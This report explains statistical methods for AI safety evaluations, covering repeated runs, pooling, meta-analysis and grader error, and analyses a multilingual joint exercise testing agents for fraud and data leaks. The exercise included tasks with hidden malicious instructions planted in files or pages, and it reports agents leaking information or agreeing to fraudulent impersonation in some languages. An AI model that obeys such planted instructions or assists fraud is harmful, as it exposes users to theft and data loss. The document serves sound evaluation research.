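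NIST's analysis covered 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, the usual formula produced intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. A reader who doesn't know which kind of accuracy an interval estimates could therefore wrongly conclude that two models differ, or that they don't.

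NIST also fitted *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models answered each question more consistently, and the questions differed more from each other. Adding questions would therefore help more than repeating them on the tables, while repeats would be relatively more useful on the logic problems. The difficulty estimates were also useful for checking the benchmark itself, since the difficulty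 labels assigned by GPQA's question writers were only weakly related to what the models found hard.

Repeats become more valuable when two models, or two settings of one model, are tested on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the between-task variation cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If a new temperature shifts the success rate by about the same amount on each of the 40 tasks in the example, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points with one run per task, 2.4 with five and 1.7 with ten, and it keeps falling with more runs. Wang found that across many benchmarks, when models are compared on the same questions, randomness between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models that each score about 50% has to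 reach 11 points to be significant if the tester runs each problem once and doesn't match the scores problem by problem. Matching them and averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

The joint exercise compared settings on the same tasks, which made ten runs more sensible than the levelling-off suggests. Seah and colleagues still found their intervals wide, particularly after splitting the data by temperature, tools and prompt. Their failure to find a significant effect from a new prompt is therefore only weak evidence that prompts don't matter.

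Detecting small improvements takes a lot of testing, even on a large benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each set-up ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of two or three points between single runs could easily be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their calculation that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a gain of one point about 36. For claims about the wider population of questions, Miller gives an example where detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, even without any randomness between runs. With 198 questions and some randomness between runs, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

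### Tasks that share a source

Ten runs of one task are an extreme case of related data. In the example above, two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.06), or 0.71. The correction for grouped cases from the first section then divides the 400 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.71, so they provide about as much information as 54 tasks run once each. A tester who treated the 400 runs as independent would report a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 6.2.

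Different tasks can also be related, for instance because they concern the same program or came from the same author. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the effect of such groups directly from the scores. The method starts with the usual squared standard error and adds

(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group,

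where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the overall average. If a model tends to do well on all the questions in one group and badly on all those in another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

The size of the correction varies by test. Miller found the factor of three on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. For RACE-H, a reading test that also has several questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times as large.

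A tester can use the same idea before collecting any data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied mathematics problems made from templates, each of which produces many versions of a problem with different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, because its formula counts problems and ignores templates. It contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% with ten.

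Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in that test, so adding more versions of the same template helped little. Qiu calculates that with only 20 templates, doubling the versions of each from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by about 2%. The hacking tests showed the same levelling-off, with tasks in place of templates and runs in place of versions.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used. Its 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. The typical standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 tasks drawn at random, and 9.0 with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Qiu estimates that the two-repository test was about as precise as a test of 26 randomly chosen tasks. Drawing repositories with equal probability also changed the mix of tasks, which made scores 3 to 4 points too low on average, a bias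 that standard errors don't measure.

Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since there was nothing to resample. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation within sources from earlier results and multiply the interval's width by the square root of the correction factor for grouped cases. For the templates, the correlation was 0.74, so with ten versions per template the interval should be about 2.8 times as wide (√(1 + 9 × 0.74)). On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as good for planning as results from ten.

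The simple formula was not accurate enough to plan the template test because it assumes an unlimited number of sources. It underpredicted the increase in the standard deviation by 13–21%, while a formula that accounted for the limited number of templates was within a few percent. Qiu's planning method uses the second formula to predict the precision of each possible design, and the tester picks one that meets the target. A team that wanted a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems could use 50 templates with two versions each, but not 20 templates with five versions each. The correlation varies between models, so a plan based on older models may fail for a new one that behaves differently.

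### Deciding when to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the stopping rules of optstop, the UK institute's tool for ending tests early. After each batch of runs, the tool calculates a 97% credible interval for the success rate. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a target the tester chooses, such as five percentage points. It applies this rule both to single items and to groups of items. A second rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

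The second rule matters for tests with few tasks. With 200 tasks and a between-task variance of 0.15, a 97% interval for similar tasks could not get much narrower than 12 points, however many times the testers repeated each task. The tool could not reach a target of five points, so without the second rule it would use every planned run.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The settings covered three kinds of scores at low, middling and high performance. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. For pass-or-fail scores it would have skipped 59–84%, less than for continuous scores, because each pass or failure carries less information. Stopping early changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

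These comparisons show that a shortened test gives nearly the same answer as the full one, but they don't show that the answer is right. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The savings also depend on the full test having many repeats to cut. Pilditch expects smaller savings on tests planned with fewer runs, and a tester who had planned 40 tasks with two runs each would have little to skip.

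Early stopping is riskiest when a model almost never succeeds, because a long string of failures produces a narrow interval near zero and the test could end just before the first success. To make the test run longer in such cases, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard. Pilditch checked the safeguard separately.

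### Solving a task at least once

An attacker who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success, so an average success rate may be the wrong measure for hacking. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider *pass@k*, the probability that a model solves a task at least once in k runs. A stricter measure is the probability that it succeeds in all k runs, which matters to someone who relies on an agent to behave properly every time.

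Two models with the same average can differ widely on these measures. Suppose two models both average 50%, but one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has a 50% chance on every task. The first model's pass@10 is also 50%, while the second will solve 99.9% of tasks at least once in ten runs. With repeated attempts, the second model can therefore break into nearly every target on the list, while the first can break into only half of them. For the same reason, a reported attack success rate rises when testers allow more attempts, as the section on AILuminate explains.

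Real agents fall between these extremes. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. In the joint exercise, the share of Intercode tasks that Model F solved at least once in ten runs was 57 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

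Testers can estimate pass@k from more than k runs of a task. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k of those runs that contain at least one success. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs and k = 5, 231 of the 252 possible sets contain a success, so the estimate is 92%. But if k equals the number of runs, each task counts as either solved or unsolved. One lucky success in ten runs then counts as much as ten successes, and the repeats no longer show how much the result might change if the test were run again.

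For this reason, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Don't Pass@k* that models be ranked by their average success rate, reported with a credible interval. They ran 11 models 80 times each on problems from mathematics contests. On one contest, the ranking by averages took about 27 runs to settle into its final order, and the ranking by pass@k took about 49. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never settled. However, the comparison favours averages because they judged every method against the ranking by averages after all 80 runs. A ranking by pass@k need not converge to that order, because a model that solves a few tasks reliably can have a higher average than another model and still solve fewer tasks in ten tries.

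## Pooling results across risks and tests

Repeating the same tasks soon stops reducing sampling error, and new tasks are expensive. Evaluators can also reduce the error by using the results for one risk when estimating others. HiBayES, which Luettgau and colleagues first published in May 2025, does this by treating evaluation results as a hierarchy in which runs belong to tasks, tasks to domains such as coding or fraud, and domains to AI models.

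A team might test one model for five risks, with 20 cases each, and see 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 failures. It could estimate each risk separately and report rates from 0% to 30%, or combine all 100 cases and report 12% for every risk, which assumes that every risk has the same failure rate. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each estimate towards the overall average, especially when it is based on few cases.

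### Five risks with 20 cases each

The calculation uses a Beta prior, like the Bayesian interval for ten runs, but this prior isn't flat. Its mean is 12%, the average of the five raw rates, and its *weight* is the number of imaginary earlier cases it counts for. With a weight of 30, it counts as 30 earlier cases with 3.6 failures. The pooled estimate is then

(3.6 + observed failures) / (30 + 20).

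For the risk with six failures, this gives 9.6/50, or 19.2%. A smaller weight leaves the estimates closer to the raw rates:

| Failures in 20 cases | Raw rate | Weight 5 | Weight 12 | Weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 14.4% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 30% | 26.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |

It makes sense to move the extreme rates most because luck probably contributed to them. If all five risks had a true failure rate of 12%, about one in eight such tests would still show at least one risk with six or more failures. For a risk whose true rate is 12%, pooling with a weight of 30 cuts the standard error from 7.3 percentage points to 2.9.

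Pooling affects an estimate less as data accumulate. With a weight of 30, the raw rate determines 40% of the estimate at 20 cases and 87% at 200. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends this kind of model partly for benchmarks where some tasks have far fewer questions than others, because pooling makes the scores on those tasks more stable.

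### Learning the weight

The right weight depends on how much the risks truly differ, and the data give some information about that. The five raw rates have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If every true rate were 12%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.3 points. The observed variance is therefore 2.5 times what luck would produce. For a Beta distribution with weight w and n cases per risk, the expected ratio is

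1 + (n − 1)/(w + 1),

so a ratio of 2.5 with 20 cases implies a weight of about 12. If the raw rates had been no further apart than luck predicts, the same method would have pooled them completely.

Five risks are too few to estimate the weight precisely, however. A weight of 12 makes the five counts only 1.07 times as probable as a weight of 30 does, 1.7 times as probable as a weight of 5 does, and 2.3 times as probable as they would be if all the risks had the same rate. With 50 risks in the same pattern, ten for each count, the ratio of 1.7 would rise to more than 200 and the ratio of 2.3 to about 4,000. A full Bayesian analysis averages over many possible weights instead of choosing one. But it needs a prior for the weight, or for the spread between risks, and with five risks that prior strongly affects the result.

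### The model behind HiBayES

The simplest model that Luettgau and colleagues present is for one AI model tested in several domains. Slightly condensed, it has five lines:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ) | Treats the number of correct answers in domain j as the result of nⱼ independent tries, each with success probability pⱼ |
| logit(pⱼ) = domainⱼ | Converts the probability to a scale without limits, where 50% becomes 0 and 12% becomes about −2 |
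| domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ) | Pools the domains by drawing their values from one bell curve with centre μ and spread σ |
| μ ~ a broad prior centred on 0 | Leaves the average performance open |
| σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1) | States in advance how much the domains are likely to differ |

The logit of p is ln(p/(1−p)). A small σ has the same effect as a large weight in the Beta example. The software draws thousands of plausible values for all the unknowns together and reports an average and an interval for each unknown. Larger statistical models add lines of the same form, so that subdomains vary around their domain and domains vary around their AI model.

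The last line is a strong assumption, giving a 95% probability that σ is below about 0.2. If the average failure rate is 12%, a σ of 0.2 would put roughly two thirds of domains between 10% and 14%. Twenty cases per risk are far too few to outweigh this assumption. By a rough calculation, the model would estimate all five risks at around 14%, within a point or two of one another, including the one with no failures and the one with six. Luettgau and colleagues used this prior on benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, where the data could outweigh it. A tester who used it in a small safety evaluation would get almost complete pooling.

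### Three demonstrations with plenty of data

Unequal numbers of tasks are, on their own, a weak reason to prefer HiBayES to a conventional t-test. Luettgau and colleagues first estimated how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks. They argue that a conventional t-test works poorly with such unequal numbers because a paired test needs two lists of the same length. But an ordinary two-sample test doesn't need equal lists, and they use one themselves in the next demonstration.

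HiBayES and the t-tests gave similar differences between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. On DS-1000, a test of data-science programming, the pooled 95% intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. With 1,000 questions per model, the estimates needed little correction from pooling.

The third demonstration used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. It covered four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with ten repeats per task. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed, a pattern that a plain binomial model fits poorly. A *Beta-Binomial* model, which draws each task's success probability from a Beta distribution, fitted better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

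Luettgau and colleagues also cite their best model's better fit as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the "null" model they compared it with both left out reasoning effort and used a plain binomial instead of a Beta-Binomial, so the Beta-Binomial could explain the better fit. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are more direct evidence.

None of these demonstrations tests the claim that HiBayES works with fewer than 20 data points. Even GAIA, which the HiBayES paper calls a low-data case because of its ten repeats per task, supplied 11,650 runs. A direct test would draw small samples from a large benchmark and check whether pooled estimates come closer to the full results than raw rates do.

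### Pooling the joint hacking tests

Seah and colleagues applied HiBayES to all the runs of the joint hacking exercise. They tried several statistical models and chose a Beta-Binomial one that placed tasks within benchmarks, partially pooled the two AI models, and let temperature affect each AI model differently. A version with an extra level for domains fitted slightly worse.

The analysis confirmed that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E tended to do better than Model F, though their credible intervals overlapped slightly. Only Model E did worse at higher temperatures, and its average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15.

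The two AI models may not really differ in their sensitivity to temperature. The testers always ran Model F with additional settings that prevent a model from choosing very unlikely words, and always ran Model E without them. Seah and colleagues suggest that these settings may have protected Model F at high temperatures. Pooling can't separate the effect of the settings from a real difference between the models, because the testers didn't run either model both ways.

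The exercise also had only two AI models and two benchmarks. The spread between groups is even harder to estimate from two groups than from five, so the priors largely determined how strongly the analysis pooled the AI models. The analysis had a better basis for pooling the 119 tasks.

### One dangerous risk among mild ones

Pooling reduces the typical error across a group of risks, but it can hide the worst one, which may be the one a safety tester cares about most. Suppose the risk with six failures has a true rate of 30%, and a developer must act if any rate exceeds 25%. With a weight of 30, the pooled estimate for such a risk would average 19.2% over many tests. It would fall below the true rate more than 99% of the time, compared with 42% for the raw rate.

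Reporting only the pooled average makes this worse. In the example, the probability that the true rate is above 25% is still 15% with a weight of 30, and just over half with a weight of 5. Either figure is a good reason to run more cases on that risk. If 60 of 200 cases failed, the pooled estimate would rise to 27.7% even with a weight of 30.

A different prior can also keep an outlier's estimate from being pulled too far toward the average. A single Beta distribution with a large weight is suited to rates that cluster around one average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead uses mixtures of Beta distributions, which can represent several clusters. As a simplified example, suppose 80% of risks have a true rate of 8% and the other 20% have a rate of 30%, so the average is still about 12%. A risk with six failures in 20 cases then has a 94% chance of belonging to the 30% group, and its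 estimated rate is 29%. The tester would need earlier evidence about the two groups, because five risks are too few to identify them.

Some risks should not share an average, because partial pooling assumes that the tester has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one risk to have a higher rate than another. That might be reasonable for several kinds of fraud, but not for fraud and help with biological weapons. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which used HiBayES to study unsanctioned actions by AI models, pooled less. It gave each combination of AI model and test environment its own baseline and shared only the effects of factors that might encourage such actions. A dangerous combination could therefore keep a high baseline while results from the other combinations helped to estimate the effects of those factors.

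Testers can check whether pooling helps by predicting results they have held back. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial described later, used this kind of check to choose a model that pooled its tasks. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) also smooths subgroup scores and offers a way to validate them. With only five risks, however, such a check would also be uncertain.

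The prior's influence is hardest to avoid when data are few. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian analysis states its assumptions openly, so other researchers can criticise them. They add that results from related models or benchmarks are informative, and that it is often unreasonable to treat every success rate as equally likely. They recommend mild priors and a *prior predictive check*, in which the tester simulates results from the prior alone and looks for implausible ones. Arawjo sees the appeal of Bayesian methods but chose a conventional approach for evalstats, partly because users may find priors hard to set and many Bayesian methods need more computation.

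One compromise is to use earlier results but give them little weight. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the mean of its prior from public evaluation results but gives the prior a weight of only two cases. In the five-risk example, a weight of two would put the estimate for the worst risk at 28.4%, removing most of the benefit and most of the danger of pooling.

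Being open about the prior helps readers only if they can see how much it affects the estimates. A tester could report the estimates under several weights, as in the table above. If a risk is above the threshold under one reasonable weight and below it under another, 20 cases were too few to show which side it is on.

### When two models count as equivalent

Luettgau and colleagues also offer a rule for comparing two AI models by their 95% intervals. The models differ if the intervals don't overlap, and perform equivalently if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Partial overlap is inconclusive. The rule can provide evidence of no difference, which they consider a great advantage over conventional tests.

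The rule is mistaken because a small sample can make one interval wide enough to contain another. If one model fails 3 of 10 runs, its interval extends from roughly 10% to 60%. A second model that fails 100 of 500 runs has an interval of 17% to 24%, which lies inside the first. Under the rule, the two models count as equivalent, although the first model's failure rate could be anywhere from 10 points lower to 40 points higher than the second's. If the testers continued to 500 runs and the first model still failed 30% of them, its interval would be 26% to 34%, and the models would count as different under the same rule.

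The rule also fails when there is plenty of data. If two models failed 20.0% and 20.1% of 10,000 runs each, their intervals would partly overlap and the comparison would count as inconclusive, even though the two failure rates are practically the same.

A sound test of equivalence starts with a margin, the largest difference the tester is willing to ignore. Two models count as equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference between them lies within that margin. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used a margin of one percentage point to compare ways of combining human and AI decisions. If two models each fail 10% of the time, showing that their failure rates are within five percentage points of each other takes about 280 independent cases per model, even if the observed rates are identical.

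*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for agents that do company work, shows why the margin matters. In one of its main comparisons, pooled over six AI models, the difference was 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +2.9. A reader who considers five points negligible could treat that result as equivalence. In another, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +5.2. Neither difference was significant, but the second could still be slightly larger than five points.

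### Combining results from several teams

When several teams test the same models, adding up their raw counts looks like an easy way to get a larger sample. It can reverse the comparison. In this invented example, Team 1 uses tempting prompts and Team 2 uses mild ones:

| | Model A failures | Model B failures |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Team 2 | 2 of 50 (4%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
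| Added together | 62 of 250 (25%) | 36 of 250 (14%) |

Model A fails less often in both teams' tests but looks much worse in the combined results, because most of its runs used the tempting prompts. The combined difference would be statistically significant under an ordinary significance test.

Meta-analysis avoids this by comparing the models within each team first and then averaging the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Here Model A's estimated failure rate is about 5 percentage points lower than Model B's, with an interval from 11 points lower to 1 point higher. This is weak evidence that Model A fails less often.

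Teams may also get different answers because they use different protocols. A *random-effects meta-analysis* allows for this by assuming that each team measures a slightly different true value. The *between-team variance*, written τ², describes how much those values vary. Each team's result gets the weight

1 / (v + τ²),

where v is the square of that team's standard error. The method is another form of partial pooling, with teams in place of risks.

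Suppose three teams each test one model on 400 cases and report failure rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Their sampling error is typically about 1.5 points, but their results have a standard deviation of 5 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a between-team standard deviation of about 4.8 points. Pooling all 1,200 cases gives a failure rate of 10%, with an interval of 8.4% to 11.8%. A random-effects analysis also gives 10%, but with an interval of about 4% to 16%.

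Even that margin is probably too narrow, since three teams are too few to give a good estimate of how much teams vary. A common correction widens it to more than 12 points either way. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI models grade short answers, had a similar shortage of studies and used a Bayesian version of its model to avoid overconfidence.

Running more cases per team would hardly make the average more precise. With a between-team standard deviation of 4.8 points, the standard error of the average over three teams can't fall below 2.8 points, however many cases each team runs. A team with 4,000 cases would get only about twice the weight in the average of a team with 40, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between protocols. Adding teams reduces this uncertainty but doesn't correct an error that all teams share, such as graders missing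 the same failures.

### Collecting results in one format

To do a meta-analysis, researchers need to know how many cases each team ran and how it ran them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for evaluation results and a public repository to hold them. A record can include who ran the test, the model's settings, the score, its uncertainty and the individual answers. Software converts results to this format from three widely used testing tools, including Inspect, which the UK institute developed. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 summary results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

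Many of these results lack details that a meta-analysis needs. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of the 31 source formats supplied various details. Averaged across formats, the number of samples appeared in only 30% of records and the temperature in 23%. If a record gives neither the number of cases nor a standard error, nobody can tell how much weight its score deserves.

The repository keeps conflicting results instead of choosing between them. LLaMA 65B, for example, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark because different testing software produced them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes Leshem Choshen, a senior leader of the project: "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light."

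Individual answers can show why results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with published records. On one benchmark, the two versions used different examples despite following the same recipe. On another, one model's published answers were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. OpenEval, a separate repository, also stores results question by question, so researchers can compare models on the same items.

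Anyone who pools these records has to remove duplicates first. Every Eval Ever gives each submitted run its own identifier, so the same result could enter twice from different sources. A meta-analysis would then count it as two independent findings. Batzner and colleagues leave finding duplicates to the analyst, although they plan to provide tools for it.

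## Fraud and data-leak tests in nine languages

A shared format for results can't fix differences in how teams grade. The other half of the network's third joint exercise, run alongside the hacking tasks, gives an idea of how large those differences can be. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the main tests on one platform, but teams from several countries translated the tasks and graded the results.

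Seah and colleagues tested two agents, Model A (a larger closed model) and Model B (a smaller open one), for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. The agents worked in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, using simulated tools that sent no real emails and moved no real money. Each agent attempted each task once per language. People then graded the full record of every run, and so did two other language models, Model C and Model D.

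### What counted as a pass

The tasks covered three scenarios, each with its own definition of safe behaviour:

| Scenario | Tasks | What the agent had to do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user asks for something harmful | 93 | Refuse outright |
| A harmless request leads to a file or page containing a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | Avoid the hidden instruction without refusing the request |
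| A harmless request is vague or has a risk the user overlooked | 25 | Complete it safely or ask for clarification |

These counts come from Kenya's results for Kiswahili and add up to 156, the official number of tasks per language. The exercise's list of source datasets adds up to 158, with 79 tasks for each risk. Kenya had 77 fraud tasks, and the two missing ones seem to be requests from malicious users. Two tasks would change an overall pass rate by less than one percentage point.

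The definition of a pass matters far more. An agent that refused every request would pass all 93 malicious tasks and fail the other 63, for a pass rate of 60%. Neither tested agent scored that high in any language. The overall rate mixes safety with usefulness, and France's team recommended reporting each scenario separately.

### Differences between languages

Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across the nine languages and averaged 46%. Model B's ranged from 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of two percentage points amounts to only about three tasks.

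Chance alone would produce some spread. At a pass rate of 46%, the standard error for 156 tasks is 4 points, so the highest and lowest of nine independent samples with the same true rate would typically be about 12 points apart. Model A's highest and lowest scores were 24 points apart, and chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one in a thousand such tests. For Model B, chance would typically produce a spread of about 10 points, and the actual spread was 21.

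Every language used translations of the same tasks, so the samples were not independent. This strengthens the evidence because much of the variation between tasks cancels out, as it does when two models attempt the same tasks. Korea's team compared 239 pairs of English and Korean results. The two grades matched in 180 pairs. In the other 59, the agent passed only in English 50 times and only in Korean 9 times. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 19 million tries. Many tasks appear twice because the pairs include both agents, but half as many pairs with the same split would still give a p-value below 0.001.

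So the scores really do differ between languages, but this doesn't mean the agents are less safe in some languages, because other things changed along with the language.

Some tasks contained a translated name while the corresponding tool still had the original, which could make the tool fail. In one Hindi task, the tool needed an exact match, so one agent failed because it changed Hindi names into English, while the other kept the names and succeeded. The Hindi translators also replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money, which slightly changed the task.

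Tools also failed more often in some languages. In Telugu, about 14% of Model A's leakage tasks ended in a technical failure, compared with 1.3% in English. Such failures lower the pass rate on harmless requests, but they can raise it on tasks with a hidden instruction, because an agent that can't carry out the instruction passes. Canada's team suspected that these failures explained why Model B leaked less in Farsi than in English, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

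The teams also treated ungradable runs differently. Some annotators were more willing than others to mark a run as impossible to assess instead of choosing pass or fail. The exercise's formula divides passes by all tasks, so an ungradable run counts against the agent. Korea reported a pass rate of about 20% for Model B in Korean. Its detailed percentages fit 22 passes in 107 tasks, which suggests it left out the ungradable runs. Dividing 22 passes by all 156 tasks gives 14%, the lowest rate in the exercise.

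Finally, each task was run only once, so some differences on individual tasks will be due to chance. Both agents refused to impersonate a phone company's customer service when asked in English but agreed when asked in Telugu. Their safeguards could be weaker in Telugu, but only repeated runs in both languages could show whether the difference is consistent.

### Ninety small groups

The exercise had five combinations of risk and scenario, because only the leakage tests included vague or risky harmless requests. With two agents and nine languages, there were 90 groups of 13 to 64 tasks each. Even with its scenarios combined, each risk had only about 78 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

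In Canada's tests, Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on leakage. The margin of error on that difference is about 12 points if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, so the difference may be due to chance. The explanation given by the team, which saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, may still be right.

The more groups a reader compares, the more false positives they should expect. Comparing each of the eight other languages with English, for both agents and all five combinations, takes 80 tests. If there were no real differences and each test had a 5% risk of a false positive, about four would look significant. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 98%.

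The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 80 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0006. If an agent passes 21 of 25 tasks in English, it would have to pass 8 or fewer in another language for the difference to meet that threshold. Arawjo considers the correction too strict when comparisons share the same items, as they did here, and recommends methods that account for the overlap.

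Statistical corrections can't make up for having too few cases. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small model, using repeated draws from 120 real test items. With 20 items per draw, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best one 43% of the time. After a correction for all 28 pairs of prompts, the analysis almost never made a false claim, but it ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% when each draw had 80 items.

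Some differences are too large to put down to chance, even in a tiny group. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions in Kiswahili, but only 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin. Fisher's test comparing Kiswahili with Mandarin gives a p-value of about three in a million. An agent is unlikely to be safe on all 13 tasks in one language and unsafe on 12 of them in another. A difference in translation, tool failures or grading seems more likely, but finding out which would require reading the 26 transcripts.

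### Equal totals from different grades

The model graders' verdicts on whether a run had passed often differed from people's. Depending on the language, Model C's verdicts differed on 15% to 36% of tasks and Model D's on 23% to 41%. The summary by Seah and colleagues gives averages of about 23% for Model C and about 28% for Model D.

In one disagreement between human and model graders, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the models treated the request as harmless. In others, the agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure, but some model graders passed it because the agent had not finished the task. The grading prompt required the models to work out the scenario themselves, although the testers already knew it. France's team wrote an alternative prompt without this step.

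The share of disagreements doesn't show how far a grader shifts the score, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Japan's team published pass rates in English from both human grades and one model grader. Converted into counts, they are:

| Scenario | Model A, people | Model A, model grader | Model B, people | Model B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user (93 tasks) | 46 | 61 | 31 | 49 |
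| Hidden instruction (38) | 25 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Vague or risky request (25) | 17 | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| All 156 | 88 (56%) | 88 (56%) | 41 (26%) | 72 (46%) |

(Japan warns that its letters for the models may not match the main report's, but its figures for the two agents are close to Australia's, so they are very probably the same.)

Human grading and model grading gave Model A the same total, even though they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The model grader was too lenient towards malicious requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and for Model A these errors happened to cancel out. For Model B they did not, and the pass rate was 20 points higher under model grading than under human grading. The gap between the agents was therefore 30 points under human grading but 10 under model grading. A tester who checked the model grader only on Model A's total would have trusted it and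 then underestimated the difference between the agents.

### From grader errors to a reported rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The *hit rate*, h, is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the reported rate is

p × h + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. A grader with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would correctly flag 8% of all runs and wrongly flag another 4.5%, so it would report 12.5%. A grader with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would report 6.8%. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. At a true rate of 1%, the first grader would report about 5.8%, and 86% of the runs it flagged would be safe.

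*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second joint exercise, in which it tested two chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. On average, people judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's.

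The model grader seemed more reliable than in the agent tests. It disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, and four of the ten languages had rates of 5% or less. But Japan's detailed results for 400 prompts per model show how misleading a low rate of disagreement can be:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people judged unacceptable | 81 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |
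| Of these, flagged by the model grader | 41 | 11 |
| Hit rate | 51% | 37% |
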